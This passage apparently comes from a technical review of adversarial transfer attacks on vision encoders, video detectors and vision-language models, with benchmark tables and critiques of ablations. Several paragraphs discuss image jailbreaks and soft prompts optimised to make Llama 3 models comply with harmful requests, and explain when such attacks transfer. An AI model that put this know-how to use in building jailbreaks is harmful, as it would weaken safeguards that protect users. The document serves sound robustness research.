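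Evidence that flatter regions of the loss give better transfer came before the theory. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023) found this but acknowledged that a theoretical analysis was lacking. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024) compared attack methods by how much the loss varied around their adversarial examples. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the rank correlation between transfer and the standard deviation of the loss was −0.92. With Inception-v3 it was −1, so methods with less variation always transferred better. The correlations between transfer and the slope of the loss were −0.90 and −0.87, respectively.

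These correlations compare whole attack methods, which differ in more than flatness. For example, a method that averages gradients over many altered copies of an image might flatten the loss and improve transfer for separate reasons.

Flatness also can't correct every mismatch. In the two-pixel example, the surrogate's squared displacement is 9 when the attacker changes the first pixel, and it stays at or above 7.29 within a distance of 0.1. For the second pixel, these values are 4 and 3.24. An attacker who maximises the lowest nearby value therefore still chooses the first pixel, which has the smaller effect on the victim. The victim's encoder is sensitive to different pixels, so its surface is not a shifted copy of the surrogate's.

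Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, object that the usual measures can mistake a poor region for a flat one. Let $L$ be an attack loss that is low when the attack succeeds, and let $B_\xi$ be the neighbourhood of radius $\xi$ around the adversarial example $x'$. They define zeroth-order flatness by the largest rise in the loss, and first-order flatness by the largest gradient:

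$$\Psi_0 = \max_{y\in B_\xi}\big(L(y)-L(x')\big), \qquad \Psi_1 = \xi\max_{y\in B_\xi}\lVert\nabla L(y)\rVert_2.$$

Zhang and colleagues argue that attacks based on $\Psi_0$ can get stuck when the radius or the search steps are too small. Attacks based on $\Psi_1$ can settle on a small flat patch surrounded by steep slopes, which they call deceptive flatness. Their objective uses a weighted average of the two measures.

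If an attacker could compute both measures exactly over a Euclidean neighbourhood, $\Psi_1$ alone would be enough, because the loss cannot rise by more than the radius times the largest gradient. So $\Psi_0 \le \Psi_1$, and a region with a small $\Psi_1$ is flat by both definitions. Deceptive flatness can still occur because attackers check only a few points, or because the steep slopes lie outside the radius. Suppose the loss is 0.1 up to a distance of 1 and 0.9 beyond it. With a radius of 0.5 the region looks flat, but the attack fails on a victim whose loss surface is shifted by 1.2.

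Zhang and colleagues also bound the victim's average loss near the adversarial example by the sum of the surrogate's loss, the flatness penalty and a term for the largest discrepancy between the surrogate and the victim in that neighbourhood. The attacker cannot control the discrepancy. If it is simply the largest difference between the two models' losses, it already limits the victim's loss at $x'$ without any flatness penalty. Flatness has a clearer purpose in Zheng and colleagues' bound, where it helps an attack generalise from the sampled surrogates to the population they came from. Flatness does not make the surrogates more like the victims in either bound.

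### Perturbations added to representations

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, reached a conclusion that might seem to rule out embedding-level attacks. They argue that attacks on a model's input can transfer, whereas attacks on its internal representations cannot unless the models' representations are geometrically aligned. Their theorem considers two networks that compute the same function in different coordinates. The first applies a head $w$ to a representation $\phi(x)$ with $H$ dimensions. The second uses

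$$\tilde\phi(x) = Q^{-1}\phi(x), \qquad \tilde w = Q^\top w,$$

where $Q$ is an invertible matrix. The two changes cancel, so the networks give identical outputs for every input.

Now suppose the attacker adds a vector $h$ directly to the representation. The output of the first network changes by $w\cdot h$, but adding the same vector to the second network changes its output by $w\cdot Qh$. The two changes are equal for every $h$ only if $w^\top Q = w^\top$. Gupta and colleagues then take $Q$ to be a random rotation, possibly with a reflection. Under an L2 budget, the best attack on the first network points along $w$, and the share of its effect that transfers is

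$$T = \frac{w\cdot Qw}{\lVert w\rVert_2^2}.$$

This is the cosine of the angle between $w$ and a random direction. It is negative half the time, in which case the attack pushes the second network's output the wrong way. Its average is 0, its variance is $1/H$, and for large $H$ its average absolute value is

$$\mathbb{E}|T| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}.$$

At VideoMAE's 768 dimensions, this is about 0.03. Large values are very rare, because

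$$\Pr(|T|\ge t) \le 2\exp\!\big(-\tfrac12(H-1)t^2\big).$$

The probability that at least a fifth of the effect transfers, in either direction, is below one in two million. Gupta and colleagues also report experiments on classifiers and language models that support the distinction.

### Perturbations added to pixels

An embedding-level attack is an input attack under Gupta and colleagues' definition because the attacker adds the perturbation to the pixels and uses the embedding only to calculate the loss. The victim then embeds the altered image in its own coordinates.

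A two-dimensional example shows the difference. Suppose the surrogate has $J = \mathrm{diag}(3,2)$ and its head outputs the first coordinate. Changing the first pixel by 1 moves the embedding by $(3,0)$ and the output by 3. Now rotate the representation by 90 degrees and adjust the head to match, so that it outputs the second coordinate. The same pixel change moves the rotated embedding by $(0,3)$ and the output again by 3. But adding the original displacement, $(3,0)$, directly to the rotated embedding would not change the output.

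Rotation also preserves the loss that the attacker optimises. For any pixel perturbation,

$$\lVert Q^{-1}f(x+\delta) - Q^{-1}f(x)\rVert_2 = \lVert f(x+\delta)-f(x)\rVert_2,$$

because a rotation doesn't change lengths. It doesn't change angles either, so the cosine distance stays the same, as do all the dot products in InfoNCE. With any of these losses, the attacker would get the same gradients from either network and, from the same starting noise, find the same perturbation. In terms of the singular value decomposition, the rotation changes the embedding directions $u_i$ but leaves the pixel patterns $v_i$ and the gains $\sigma_i$ alone.

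The L1 distance is an exception because it depends on the coordinate axes. A displacement of $(3,0)$ has an L1 length of 3, but rotating it by 45 degrees increases that length to 4.24. An attack that uses L1, as TVA partly does, could therefore find different perturbations on the two networks. Each perturbation would still harm both networks equally, because the networks compute the same function of the pixels.

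The rotation theorem would apply to an attacker who tampered with stored features. Detectors such as ActionFormer work from features extracted in advance, so an attacker could in principle alter the feature files without touching the video. A change designed for one encoder's features would be unlikely to work on a rotated encoder's features.

Gupta and colleagues extend their argument to vision-language models in which a projector passes image features to the language model. They suggest that an altered image in these models acts more like a perturbed representation than perturbed data, and that this explains why image jailbreaks, which make a model comply with harmful requests, have failed to transfer. The explanation is plausible for attacks that need a particular response, because a different projector may map the same feature change to an unrelated direction. An untargeted attack needs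 only a wrong answer, so many directions can succeed. If the victim reuses the surrogate's image encoder, its projector receives exactly the displacement the attacker computed.

### Encoders that differ by more than a rotation

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may differ by more than random rotations. A more general case is a victim whose embedding is $Af(x)$, where $A$ is an invertible matrix that can stretch some directions and shrink others. Let $a_{\max}$ and $a_{\min}$ be its largest and smallest singular values. A displacement $d$ in the surrogate becomes $Ad$ in the victim, and

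$$a_{\min}\lVert d\rVert_2 \le \lVert Ad\rVert_2 \le a_{\max}\lVert d\rVert_2.$$

The surrogate's best perturbation therefore moves the victim by at least $a_{\min}/a_{\max}$ of the largest displacement possible within the budget. For a rotation, this ratio is 1. The earlier two-pixel victim corresponds to $A = \mathrm{diag}(1/6, 1)$, which guarantees a sixth of the largest displacement. The attack achieves a quarter, 0.5 out of a possible 2.

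A smaller displacement doesn't always mean less harm. Suppose the surrogate's head outputs the first coordinate of its embedding, and the victim's head outputs six times the first coordinate of its own. Changing the first pixel moves the surrogate's embedding by 3 and the victim's by 0.5, but both outputs change by 3. The two networks compute the same function, so every pixel attack transfers perfectly between them. A reader who compared only the embedding distances would wrongly conclude that this attack had overfitted the surrogate.

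Cosine similarity can change even more than distance. Suppose the clean embedding is $(1,1)$ and an attack turns it by 90 degrees on the surrogate. If the new embedding is $(1,-1)$, the same matrix $A$ makes the angle on the victim 161 degrees. If it is $(-1,1)$, the angle on the victim is only 19 degrees. The surrogate's cosine loss is the same in both cases. Adding a constant vector to every embedding also changes cosine similarities, but not distances.

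Independently trained encoders may not be related by any such matrix, because they can respond to different pixel patterns. To first order, a 768-dimensional embedding responds to at most 768 independent patterns out of the 150,528 possible in a 224-by-224 colour image. If the surrogate's and the victim's patterns were unrelated, on average only 0.5 per cent of the perturbation's squared length would lie in the patterns that affect the victim. Pulfer and colleagues found that pixel perturbations rarely transferred between independently trained encoders. Different pixel patterns are a more likely explanation than rotation, because if the encoders had differed only by a rotation, the perturbations would have moved the victims' embeddings as far as the surrogates'.

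## Measurements of surrogate overfitting

Theory explains how an attack can get stronger against its surrogate while getting weaker against a victim, but not how often this happens or by how much. The benchmark by Wang and colleagues provides the largest set of comparable measurements. It covers image classifiers, and most of its attacks use labels, so it measures overfitting in transfer attacks generally rather than in attacks on embeddings in particular. Smaller studies have looked for the cause by tracking embeddings, removing the content of the image or controlling how closely the surrogate and the victim are related.

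### One step against ten

Wang and colleagues computed perturbations for 1,000 ImageNet-style images on ResNet-50, with a budget of 16/255. They tested the perturbed images on twelve other models: three convolutional networks, four vision transformers and five defended models. The defended models were an adversarially trained network, a randomised smoothing model and three that clean the image before classifying it. FGSM used the whole budget in one step, and the iterative attacks took ten steps of 1.6/255.

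The published averages include the surrogate. The means below, all in per cent, leave it out.

| Attack | Surrogate | Convolutional | Transformers | Defended | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2 | 45.2 | 16.0 | 28.9 | 28.7 |
| I-FGSM | 99.6 | 29.3 | 12.3 | 24.6 | 21.7 |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9 | 49.6 | 22.8 | 31.5 | 33.1 |

Going from one step to ten doubled success on the surrogate but lowered it on all twelve other models. Dong and colleagues found the same pattern in 2017, but the models attacked here also include transformers and defences. Adding momentum more than recovered the lost transfer while changing success on the surrogate by less than half a point. Success on the surrogate is therefore a very poor predictor of transfer. OPS, which averages gradients over many randomly transformed and perturbed copies of the image, fooled the surrogate on 99.8 per cent of images, almost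 the same as I-FGSM, but reached a mean of 90.4 per cent on the other twelve models.

Overfitting may not explain the whole drop from FGSM to I-FGSM, because the two attacks also produce perturbations of different sizes. FGSM moves almost every pixel value by the full 16 levels. Ten I-FGSM steps with random signs would move a value by only 3.9 levels on average. Real I-FGSM attacks probably fall between these extremes, but the benchmark doesn't report the size of the finished perturbations. A cleaner test would record success on the victim models after each step and compare perturbations of equal size.

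Wang and colleagues' definition of success rate includes mistakes the victim models would have made without an attack. The adversarially trained model misclassified 40.0 per cent of images under FGSM, 39.7 per cent under I-FGSM and 40.6 per cent under MI-FGSM. Because these rates barely differ, they probably consist mostly of errors the model also makes on clean images. The smoothing model shows the same pattern at about 27 per cent. Without these two models, the mean success rate is 27.7 per cent for FGSM and 19.4 per cent for I-FGSM, a slightly wider gap than when they are included.

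An attack's success also depends on how vulnerable the victim model is. FGSM fooled VGG-16 on 54.6 per cent of images, compared with 49.2 per cent for the surrogate used to compute the attack.

### Feature-level losses in the same benchmark

Most feature-level attacks in the benchmark use MI-FGSM as their optimiser, so MI-FGSM with the ordinary cross-entropy loss is the natural baseline for them.

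| Attack | Surrogate | Convolutional | Transformers | Defended | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 99.9 | 49.6 | 22.8 | 31.5 | 33.1 |
| ILA | 98.7 | 55.6 | 25.1 | 29.4 | 34.5 |
| FIA | 98.0 | 59.1 | 24.7 | 31.8 | 36.2 |
| NAA | 84.7 | 52.8 | 31.2 | 31.9 | 36.9 |
| DANAA | 96.8 | 79.6 | 41.3 | 43.0 | 51.6 |
| RPA | 95.1 | 82.7 | 52.2 | 46.2 | 57.3 |
| P2FA | 100.0 | 93.2 | 69.5 | 48.8 | 66.8 |
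| BFA | 98.4 | 90.4 | 73.5 | 52.3 | 68.9 |

The best-known feature attacks, ILA, FIA and NAA, beat momentum by less than four percentage points. With 1,000 images, a success rate near 35 per cent on a single victim has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so ILA's lead in particular may be due to chance. The benchmark also tests only one surrogate with fixed settings, and a different choice of layer might help these attacks.

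The newer attacks do much better. RPA differs from FIA mainly in how it computes the feature weights, yet its mean is 21 points higher. A feature attack's success therefore depends heavily on which features it targets. BFA and P2FA roughly double the baseline, and their advantage is greatest on transformers, which differ most from the surrogate.

All seven feature attacks in the table rely on a classifier's output. The benchmark's closest match to an attack on open encoders is DSVA, which trains a generator to produce perturbations that lower the cosine similarity between clean and adversarial features in two self-supervised encoders, DINO and MAE. These perturbations fooled the thirteen classifiers on an average of 58.5 per cent of images, ranging from 15.3 per cent for one of the cleaning defences to 90.5 per cent for MobileNet-v2.

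This result seems to conflict with Pulfer and colleagues' finding that perturbations rarely transfer between independently trained encoders. But Pulfer and colleagues optimised each perturbation for one image, whereas DSVA's generator has to work on many training images and two encoders at once. This makes it less able to exploit the details of how one encoder responds to one image. DSVA's success shows that attacks on label-free features can transfer, but not that an ordinary distance attack on a single encoder will.

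### How far the victim's embedding moves

Embedding distances can help show whether an attack failed because the victim's embedding barely moved or because the movement didn't change the output of the victim's head. Success rates alone can't distinguish these cases. Xia and colleagues measured the Euclidean distance between clean and adversarial embeddings for a random subset of images. They found a large gap in this distance between SAM and the CT-scan and shadow models, and a small gap between SAM and the camouflage model.

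The shadow and camouflage models both start from SAM's largest encoder, and their developers fine-tuned it by adding small trainable modules called adapters. Architecture and fine-tuning method therefore cannot explain why one gap was large and the other small. The data most likely explains the difference, since photographs of camouflaged animals resemble SAM's training images more than the shadow task does.

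An attack can succeed despite a large gap between its effects on the surrogate's and the victim's embeddings. On CT scans, Xia and colleagues describe the effect of MI-FGSM on the victim's embedding as "relatively minor", but the victim's Dice score, which measures the overlap between predicted and true organ regions, still fell from 81.88 to 40.83 per cent. The victim's head was evidently sensitive to even this small shift in the embedding.

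Raw distances can also be misleading because fine-tuning may have changed the scale of the embedding. A better measure would be the victim's displacement divided by the largest displacement that a direct attack on the victim achieves within the same budget. A ratio near 1 would mean that the surrogate attack was almost as effective as the direct attack.

In a second test, Xia and colleagues attacked SAM and the medical model directly and measured the cosine similarity between the two perturbations. Their gradient robust loss produced more similar perturbations than MI-FGSM did. Similar perturbations are good evidence that the models share weaknesses, but dissimilar ones are weak evidence that they don't, because two attacks could exploit the same weakness with opposite perturbations, which have a cosine similarity of −1.

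### Perturbations made from images with little content

If an attack mainly fits the surrogate, it should work to some extent even when it is optimised without a meaningful picture. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction*, tested this on models that match images with captions. They optimised perturbations on the original photograph, on Gaussian noise drawn afresh at every step, and on the average of all images in the dataset. Each attack reduced the similarity between image and caption on the surrogate, a CLIP model with a transformer image encoder. They then added the finished perturbation to the original photograph and tested the result on four models.

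All three kinds of perturbation fooled the surrogate. Those made from noise or from the average image lost more of their effect on ALBEF and TCL, two models that combine image and text features in shared layers, than those made from real photographs. They kept more of their effect on a second CLIP model, which has a convolutional image encoder. Perturbations made from real photographs also gave a higher cosine between the surrogate's gradient and those of ALBEF and TCL. Yu and colleagues concluded that part of every attack follows the surrogate's own tendencies instead of the image, and their method, DeBias-Attack, tries to remove that part.

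The conclusion is plausible, but the size of the effect is hard to judge because each success rate is divided by the rate on the surrogate. If each kind of perturbation has its own divisor, all three score 100 per cent on the surrogate by construction, however weak the perturbations made from noise were.

The second CLIP model may also be easier to fool. The same study includes an ordinary PGD attack that changes only the image, and the table gives its success rates (%) when the victim model has to retrieve the right caption.

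| Surrogate | ALBEF | TCL | CLIP (transformer) | CLIP (convolutional) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF | 92.2 | 24.5 | 11.0 | 14.3 |
| TCL | 35.1 | 89.1 | 10.3 | 14.6 |
| CLIP (transformer) | 3.3 | 4.8 | 69.6 | 13.5 |
| CLIP (convolutional) | 2.1 | 4.7 | 5.7 | 89.5 |

Being related to the surrogate explains less than it first appears from the third row, where attacks from the transformer CLIP transfer best to the convolutional CLIP. In the last column, attacks from ALBEF and TCL fool the convolutional CLIP slightly more often than attacks from the transformer CLIP do. The diagnostic does show a difference between kinds of input on the same victims, which a victim's general fragility can't produce alone.

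Xia and colleagues take almost the opposite view of perturbations that don't depend on the image. They train one perturbation on many images, expecting it to capture weaknesses of SAM that survive fine-tuning, and use it as a starting point for later attacks. The two views are compatible if such perturbations exploit features shared within a model family. A model fine-tuned from SAM inherits those features, but ALBEF doesn't inherit them from CLIP.

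### Models trained apart and models from one parent

Gupta and colleagues controlled the differences between models more tightly by training ten ResNet-18 networks that differed only in their random seeds. They trained the networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, to about 95 per cent accuracy. They then optimised a single perturbation to make a network assign 20 images from one class to a chosen second class. They added the perturbation either to the pixels or to the activations of one hidden layer, and attacked one, three, five or seven networks at once.

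Pixel perturbations worked about as well on other networks as on the attacked ones, or slightly less well. Perturbations of hidden activations worked on the attacked networks but mostly failed on others. Those added right after the first layer sometimes transferred, perhaps because networks trained from different seeds differ less at that depth. A larger perturbation budget strengthened the attack on the attacked networks, but neither that nor attacking more networks improved transfer.

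These results support the theorem about rotated representations, but they cover an easy case for pixel attacks. The networks shared a design and a training set, and the perturbation budgets ran from 0.25 to 1.0. If pixel values ranged from 0 to 1, even the smallest budget would be 64/255, four times the usual one for classifiers. Both kinds of attack optimised the probability of a class, so Gupta and colleagues did not test pixel perturbations computed from an embedding loss.

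In the second experiment, Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 3 model with three billion parameters separately on three datasets and saved a copy every 200 steps, up to 800. With the original, this gave thirteen closely related models. The attack was a soft prompt, a sequence of 80 vectors placed before the text and optimised to make the model comply with harmful requests. Soft prompts almost never transferred between independently developed models with the same number of dimensions. They transferred consistently among the thirteen related models, and many worked as well on the other models as on the source model they were optimised on. However, success on the source model varied widely between random seeds.

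The researchers then compared the models' internal representations of 100 text samples. The average cosine similarity was above 0.9 for every pair of related models and below 0.05 for independent pairs. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the pattern of similarities among the samples, was above 0.99 for related pairs but ranged from about 0.4 to 0.99 for independent pairs. Some independent pairs therefore looked almost identical by CKA even though soft prompts did not transfer between them.

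CKA uses only the dot products between samples within each model, so it cannot detect a rotation between two models' embeddings, which is what stops a vector from transferring. Rotation doesn't matter for pixel attacks, but CKA is still only a partial guide to their transfer, because it compares embeddings of clean inputs, while transfer depends on how embeddings respond to small changes in the pixels.

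A third result shows that transfer can depend more on the component that processes a vector than on the one that produced it. In sixteen vision-language models, no pair had similar image features immediately after the projector. But Gupta and colleagues optimised a perturbation of those features directly against the language model, and it transferred to other models. An attacker who can only change the pixels, which then pass through a different projector, doesn't have this advantage.

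### Do similar models look at the same parts of an image?

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, measured how similar models are by comparing which patches of an image matter most to each. They mapped patch importance for the SigLIP encoder, two CLIP encoders and LLaVA-1.5, a vision-language model that answers questions about images. For each pair of models, they took the top 20 per cent of patches in each map and divided the overlap of the two sets by their union.

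| Pair | Overlap of top patches | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP and CLIP ViT-L | 0.156 | 0.157 |
| SigLIP and CLIP ViT-B | 0.095 | −0.067 |
| LLaVA and CLIP ViT-L | 0.112 | 0.032 |
| LLaVA and CLIP ViT-B | 0.109 | 0.024 |
| LLaVA and caption-based map | 0.223 | 0.325 |

Two random selections of 20 per cent of the patches would have an overlap of 0.111, because they would share 4 per cent of all patches and together cover 36 per cent. The agreement between LLaVA and either CLIP encoder is therefore no better than chance. The last row uses Grad-ECLIP, a method that marks the patches that contribute most to CLIP's match between the image and a caption. Its overlap of 0.223 means the two maps share about 36 per cent of their top patches, against 20 per cent by chance.

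Zhang and colleagues take the low agreement as a reason for poor transfer, but one of their own comparisons shows that it can't be the whole reason. LLaVA-1.5 contains a CLIP ViT-L encoder, so an attacker who uses that encoder has white-box access to the victim's image features, even though the two importance maps hardly agree. The maps show where each model attends on a clean image, while transfer depends on sensitivity to a perturbation. The maps are more useful for predicting whether displaced features will affect the final answer. In support of this, captions lost more of their original keywords when the researchers masked the patches marked by Grad-ECLIP than when they masked the same number of random patches.

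### Choosing a surrogate

The best surrogate depends on the attack. Xia and colleagues attacked the base, large and huge versions of SAM and tested each perturbation on the other two, using 500 images. Against the huge model, MI-FGSM worked better with the large version as surrogate, leaving a mean average precision of 16.42 per cent, compared with 24.20 per cent with the base version. UMI-GRAT, their own attack, worked better with the base version, leaving 8.43 per cent, compared with 18.12 per cent with the large version.

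UMI-GRAT's score from the base model may also be too favourable. The attack starts from a perturbation that Xia and colleagues trained on the huge version. If they also used that perturbation here, the attack on the huge version began with information from the victim model.

Attacks usually transfer better when they use several surrogates instead of one. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, a plain attack on four convolutional networks fooled the nine models outside that group on an average of 52.2 per cent of images. MI-FGSM on ResNet-50 alone averaged 27.7 per cent on the same nine models. The four-network attack fooled ViT on only 32.2 per cent of images, so a larger group of surrogates helps less when they all have a similar design.

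An attacker can also retrain the surrogate to resist attack, but the evidence on whether this helps is mixed. A resistant model may plausibly make a better surrogate because perturbations that exploit only its own quirks have less effect, so the attack has to rely on patterns that other models also use. But the retraining may also make the surrogate sensitive to different patterns from those that ordinary victim models use.

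The benchmark contains results that fit each side. DRA fine-tunes the surrogate so that its gradients follow the distribution of real images in each class, and its mean over the twelve other models is 85.8 per cent, including 82.0 per cent on transformers. AGS trains a new surrogate with contrastive and adversarial objectives. It reaches 84.8 per cent on convolutional networks but only 33.5 per cent on transformers, where MI-FGSM on an ordinary ResNet-50 reaches 22.8 per cent. Neither test isolates the effect of robustness, because each method changes the surrogate in several ways. To settle the question, researchers would have to vary the strength of adversarial training while keeping the architecture, data and attack the same.

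### Practices that inflate transfer

Including the surrogate in an average makes any attack look more transferable. I-FGSM's published average is 27.7 per cent, but it falls to 21.7 per cent without the surrogate. The gap is wider for the attack that used four surrogate networks (66.8 against 52.2 per cent), because four of the thirteen scores in its average come from those networks.

Weak baselines have a similar effect. Wang and colleagues found that several later attacks did not outperform VMI-FGSM, an earlier method that averages gradients from the neighbourhood of the image. One of them, AI-FGTM, reaches a mean of 31.0 per cent on the twelve other models, compared with 33.1 per cent for plain momentum. Papers introducing new attacks had often left out strong earlier competitors, or had compared an attack that transforms the input with ones that only adjust the gradient. Such a comparison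 is not very informative about either technique, because the two can be combined.

Attacks also differ in how much computing time they need. On one graphics card, Xia and colleagues measured 0.32 seconds per image for MI-FGSM and 3.96 seconds for PGN, an attack that samples several nearby points at each step. UMI-GRAT took 0.36 seconds, not counting the time spent earlier training its starting perturbation on 20,000 images.

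Wang and colleagues identify two further problems in how researchers test attacks. Some evaluate perturbed images as floating-point numbers, although a real attacker would have to save them in an ordinary image format. Rounding to whole levels can change a pixel value by up to half a level, which is 3 per cent of a 16/255 budget but 25 per cent of a 2/255 budget. Rounding therefore matters more for studies of open encoders, which often use small budgets. Other researchers use old weights for standard networks. The current ResNet weights in torchvision were trained with stronger data augmentation and are more robust, so success against the old weights may overstate the threat.

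Attacks with the same stated budget don't always have the same limit on each pixel. Zhang and colleagues define their budget as an average over the image and give more of it to the regions that match the caption. With half the budget spread evenly and the rest allocated in proportion to relevance, a pixel whose relevance is twice the average may change by 1.5 times the stated $\epsilon$. An attack that limits every pixel to $\epsilon$ would be at a disadvantage in a comparison at the same stated budget.

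When an attack changes both the image and the caption, some of its transfer may come from the text. In Yu and colleagues' tests with ALBEF as the surrogate, replacing one word in the caption fooled the transformer CLIP in 29.6 per cent of cases, while the PGD attack on the image fooled it in only 11.0 per cent. A combined score therefore isn't evidence that the image perturbation avoided overfitting.

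The scoring rule can create apparent successes. For models that write captions, Yu and colleagues count an attack as successful if the similarity between image and caption falls below the mean for unaltered images. If similarities are distributed symmetrically around their mean, about half of unaltered images would also meet this test. In that case, an earlier attack's success rate of 52.7 per cent on Claude 3.5 could reflect almost no effect. Much lower rates on another model, BLIP-2, suggest that the threshold may not always have worked this way, but this can't be checked without knowing how many unaltered images meet the test.

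Repeating an attack with different random seeds captures only part of the uncertainty. Xia and colleagues ran MI-FGSM five times on a subset of their CT scans and found a mean Dice score of 31.35 per cent, with a standard deviation of 1.11. On the full dataset, the score was 40.83 per cent. The choice of images affected the score far more than the seed did, and it also changed the ranking of attacks. BSR was clearly stronger than DMI-FGSM and ILPD on the full dataset, but the three were within 1.5 points of one another on the subset.

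## Ablation experiments on contrastive losses

An ablation experiment runs an attack with and without one of its parts and compares the results. For a contrastive term, the natural comparison is with a plain distance loss, keeping the surrogate, perturbation budget and number of steps the same. Lu and colleagues made this comparison for TVA and found a large effect. They credit the effect to the two-way loss, which they say reduces overfitting by correcting gradient asymmetry, but several other explanations fit their numbers at least as well.

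### TVA's ablation on THUMOS14

Lu and colleagues used four combinations of TVA's three terms (the L1 distance, the two-way contrastive loss and the temporal term) to create perturbations on the public VideoMAE, then tested them on four action detectors. The table gives each detector's mAP in per cent, so a lower number means a stronger attack. Without an attack, the detectors scored between 49.85 and 53.17.

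| Optimiser | Loss terms | ActionFormer | TriDet | DyFADet | AdaTAD | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | L1 | 7.59 | 6.94 | 8.29 | 21.08 | 10.98 |
| I-FGSM | L1 + contrastive | 0.94 | 1.01 | 1.63 | 12.43 | 4.00 |
| I-FGSM | L1 + temporal | 5.96 | 6.61 | 6.86 | 20.15 | 9.90 |
| I-FGSM | All three | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.96 | 10.68 | 3.32 |
| MI-FGSM | L1 | 6.73 | 6.77 | 7.02 | 19.18 | 9.93 |
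| MI-FGSM | L1 + contrastive | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 4.84 | 1.42 |
| MI-FGSM | L1 + temporal | 5.46 | 6.37 | 6.53 | 17.91 | 9.07 |
| MI-FGSM | All three | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 4.07 | 1.23 |

With momentum, the contrastive term lowered the mean from 9.93 to 1.42. This drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Lu and colleagues repeated whole attacks with three random seeds on a subset of the videos, and the mean was 8.40 (standard deviation 1.23) for the L1 attack with momentum and 1.50 (standard deviation 0.30) for full TVA.

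The temporal term's contribution is much less certain. On its own, it lowered the mean by 0.86 points with momentum, which is less than the L1 attack's standard deviation across seeds. Adding it to the contrastive term gained another 0.19 points with momentum and 0.68 without. Only the 0.68-point gain is clearly larger than the full attack's seed variation, which was 0.20 points with I-FGSM.

Lu and colleagues write that removing any of the three terms weakens the attack, but every row of their ablation includes the L1 distance, so the ablation doesn't show what happens without it. A purely contrastive attack might do as well as full TVA. It would also be easier to interpret, because sign updates ignore the size of the gradient when there is only one loss.

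### Frozen and fine-tuned encoders

ActionFormer, TriDet and DyFADet contain the surrogate unchanged, so results on them can't show whether an attack overfits it. When the attack used momentum, adding the contrastive term still lowered their mean mAP from 6.84 to 0.28. Much of the term's benefit must therefore come from something other than better transfer between encoders, perhaps from moving the embeddings further or in directions to which the detectors' heads are more sensitive.

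AdaTAD fine-tunes VideoMAE and is the only one of the four detectors on which a change in transfer between encoders can be measured. When the attack used momentum, adding the contrastive term lowered AdaTAD's mAP from 19.18 to 4.84, or from 17.91 to 4.07 when both attacks included the temporal term. This is a substantial drop for a detector whose weights the attacker didn't have, but an attack that does more damage through the original VideoMAE will usually do more damage through a fine-tuned copy too, even if it overfits just as much.

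One rough check is whether the contrastive attacks do better on AdaTAD than their strength on the shared encoder would suggest. The next table includes Feature Tuning Mixup (FTM), which Lu and colleagues used as a baseline. FTM has no contrastive term and mixes perturbations into the surrogate's clean features.

| Attack | Mean mAP of the three frozen-encoder detectors | AdaTAD mAP |
|---|---|---|
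| L1, I-FGSM | 7.61 | 21.08 |
| L1, MI-FGSM | 6.84 | 19.18 |
| FTM | 3.85 | 14.17 |
| L1 + contrastive, I-FGSM | 1.19 | 12.43 |
| L1 + contrastive, MI-FGSM | 0.28 | 4.84 |

The more an attack harmed the frozen-encoder detectors, the more it harmed AdaTAD, and FTM follows the same pattern. These results don't suggest that contrastive attacks transfer unusually well for their strength. The comparison is imprecise because mAP depends on the heads as well as the encoder. mAP also cannot fall below zero, so attacks that leave it near zero may differ greatly in how far they moved the embeddings.

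With I-FGSM, the contrastive term removed 84 per cent of the remaining mAP on the frozen-encoder detectors but only 41 per cent on AdaTAD, which is hard to reconcile with a remedy that works mainly by reducing overfitting. In percentage points, however, the drop was smaller on the frozen-encoder detectors (6.4) than on AdaTAD (8.7), so neither comparison settles the matter. A better measure would be how far the embeddings move in both VideoMAE and AdaTAD after each step, but Lu and colleagues report only the victim models' final scores.

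### One-way, two-way and video-level losses

Lu and colleagues also compared three versions of the contrastive loss on the same detectors. One contrasted whole videos, another used only clean embeddings as anchors, and the third was TVA's two-way loss on individual frames. The two-way loss produced the lowest mAP.

This result is the closest Lu and colleagues come to testing gradient asymmetry directly, but they did not test a loss with only adversarial embeddings as anchors. That leaves at least two possible explanations for the two-way loss's advantage. Averaging the two directions may help, as they propose, or the adversarial-anchor loss may be better than the clean-anchor loss, in which case using it alone would work as well as the two-way loss or better. The second explanation is plausible because the adversarial-anchor loss can reward a perturbation that shifts every embedding by the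 same vector, while the clean-anchor loss does not.

When computed correctly, the two one-way gradients are also more alike than Lu and colleagues' theorem implies, so the two-way loss has less to balance. In the earlier worked batch of three inputs, their cosine similarity was 0.98. Their average was about a third longer than the clean-anchor gradient, so switching to the two-way loss would also have given the contrastive term more weight relative to the L1 distance. A fair comparison would rescale the contrastive gradient to the same length in every version.

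Using frames instead of whole videos gives each anchor more negatives, because a batch contains many more frames than videos. It also lets the attack push individual frames of a video in different directions. Lu and colleagues say the frame-level design makes the negatives more diverse. An improvement from these changes would have nothing to do with which embedding serves as the anchor.

### The temperature sweep

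Lu and colleagues varied the contrastive temperature from 1 down to 0.01 and also tried lowering it gradually from 0.1 to 0.01 during the attack. Lower temperatures made the attack stronger, and values between 0.01 and 0.07 worked best. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the greater weight that low temperatures put on hard negatives.

Temperature also changes the contrastive term's weight relative to the L1 distance. In the earlier example of 100 frames with 768-dimensional embeddings, the L1 gradient for each frame had a length of about 28, while the adversarial-anchor gradient could reach a length of 2 at a temperature of 0.01. At a temperature of 1 it could reach only 0.02, so the contrastive term would have almost no influence on the attack until the temperature was lowered.

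How far this explains the sweep depends on whether the code sums or averages the absolute differences in the L1 distance. The published formula sums them, but software often averages by default. Averaging over all frames and coordinates would divide the L1 gradient by 76,800 and reduce its length to about 0.0004. The contrastive term could then dominate at every temperature in the sweep, and the main ablation would in effect compare an L1 attack with a contrastive one.

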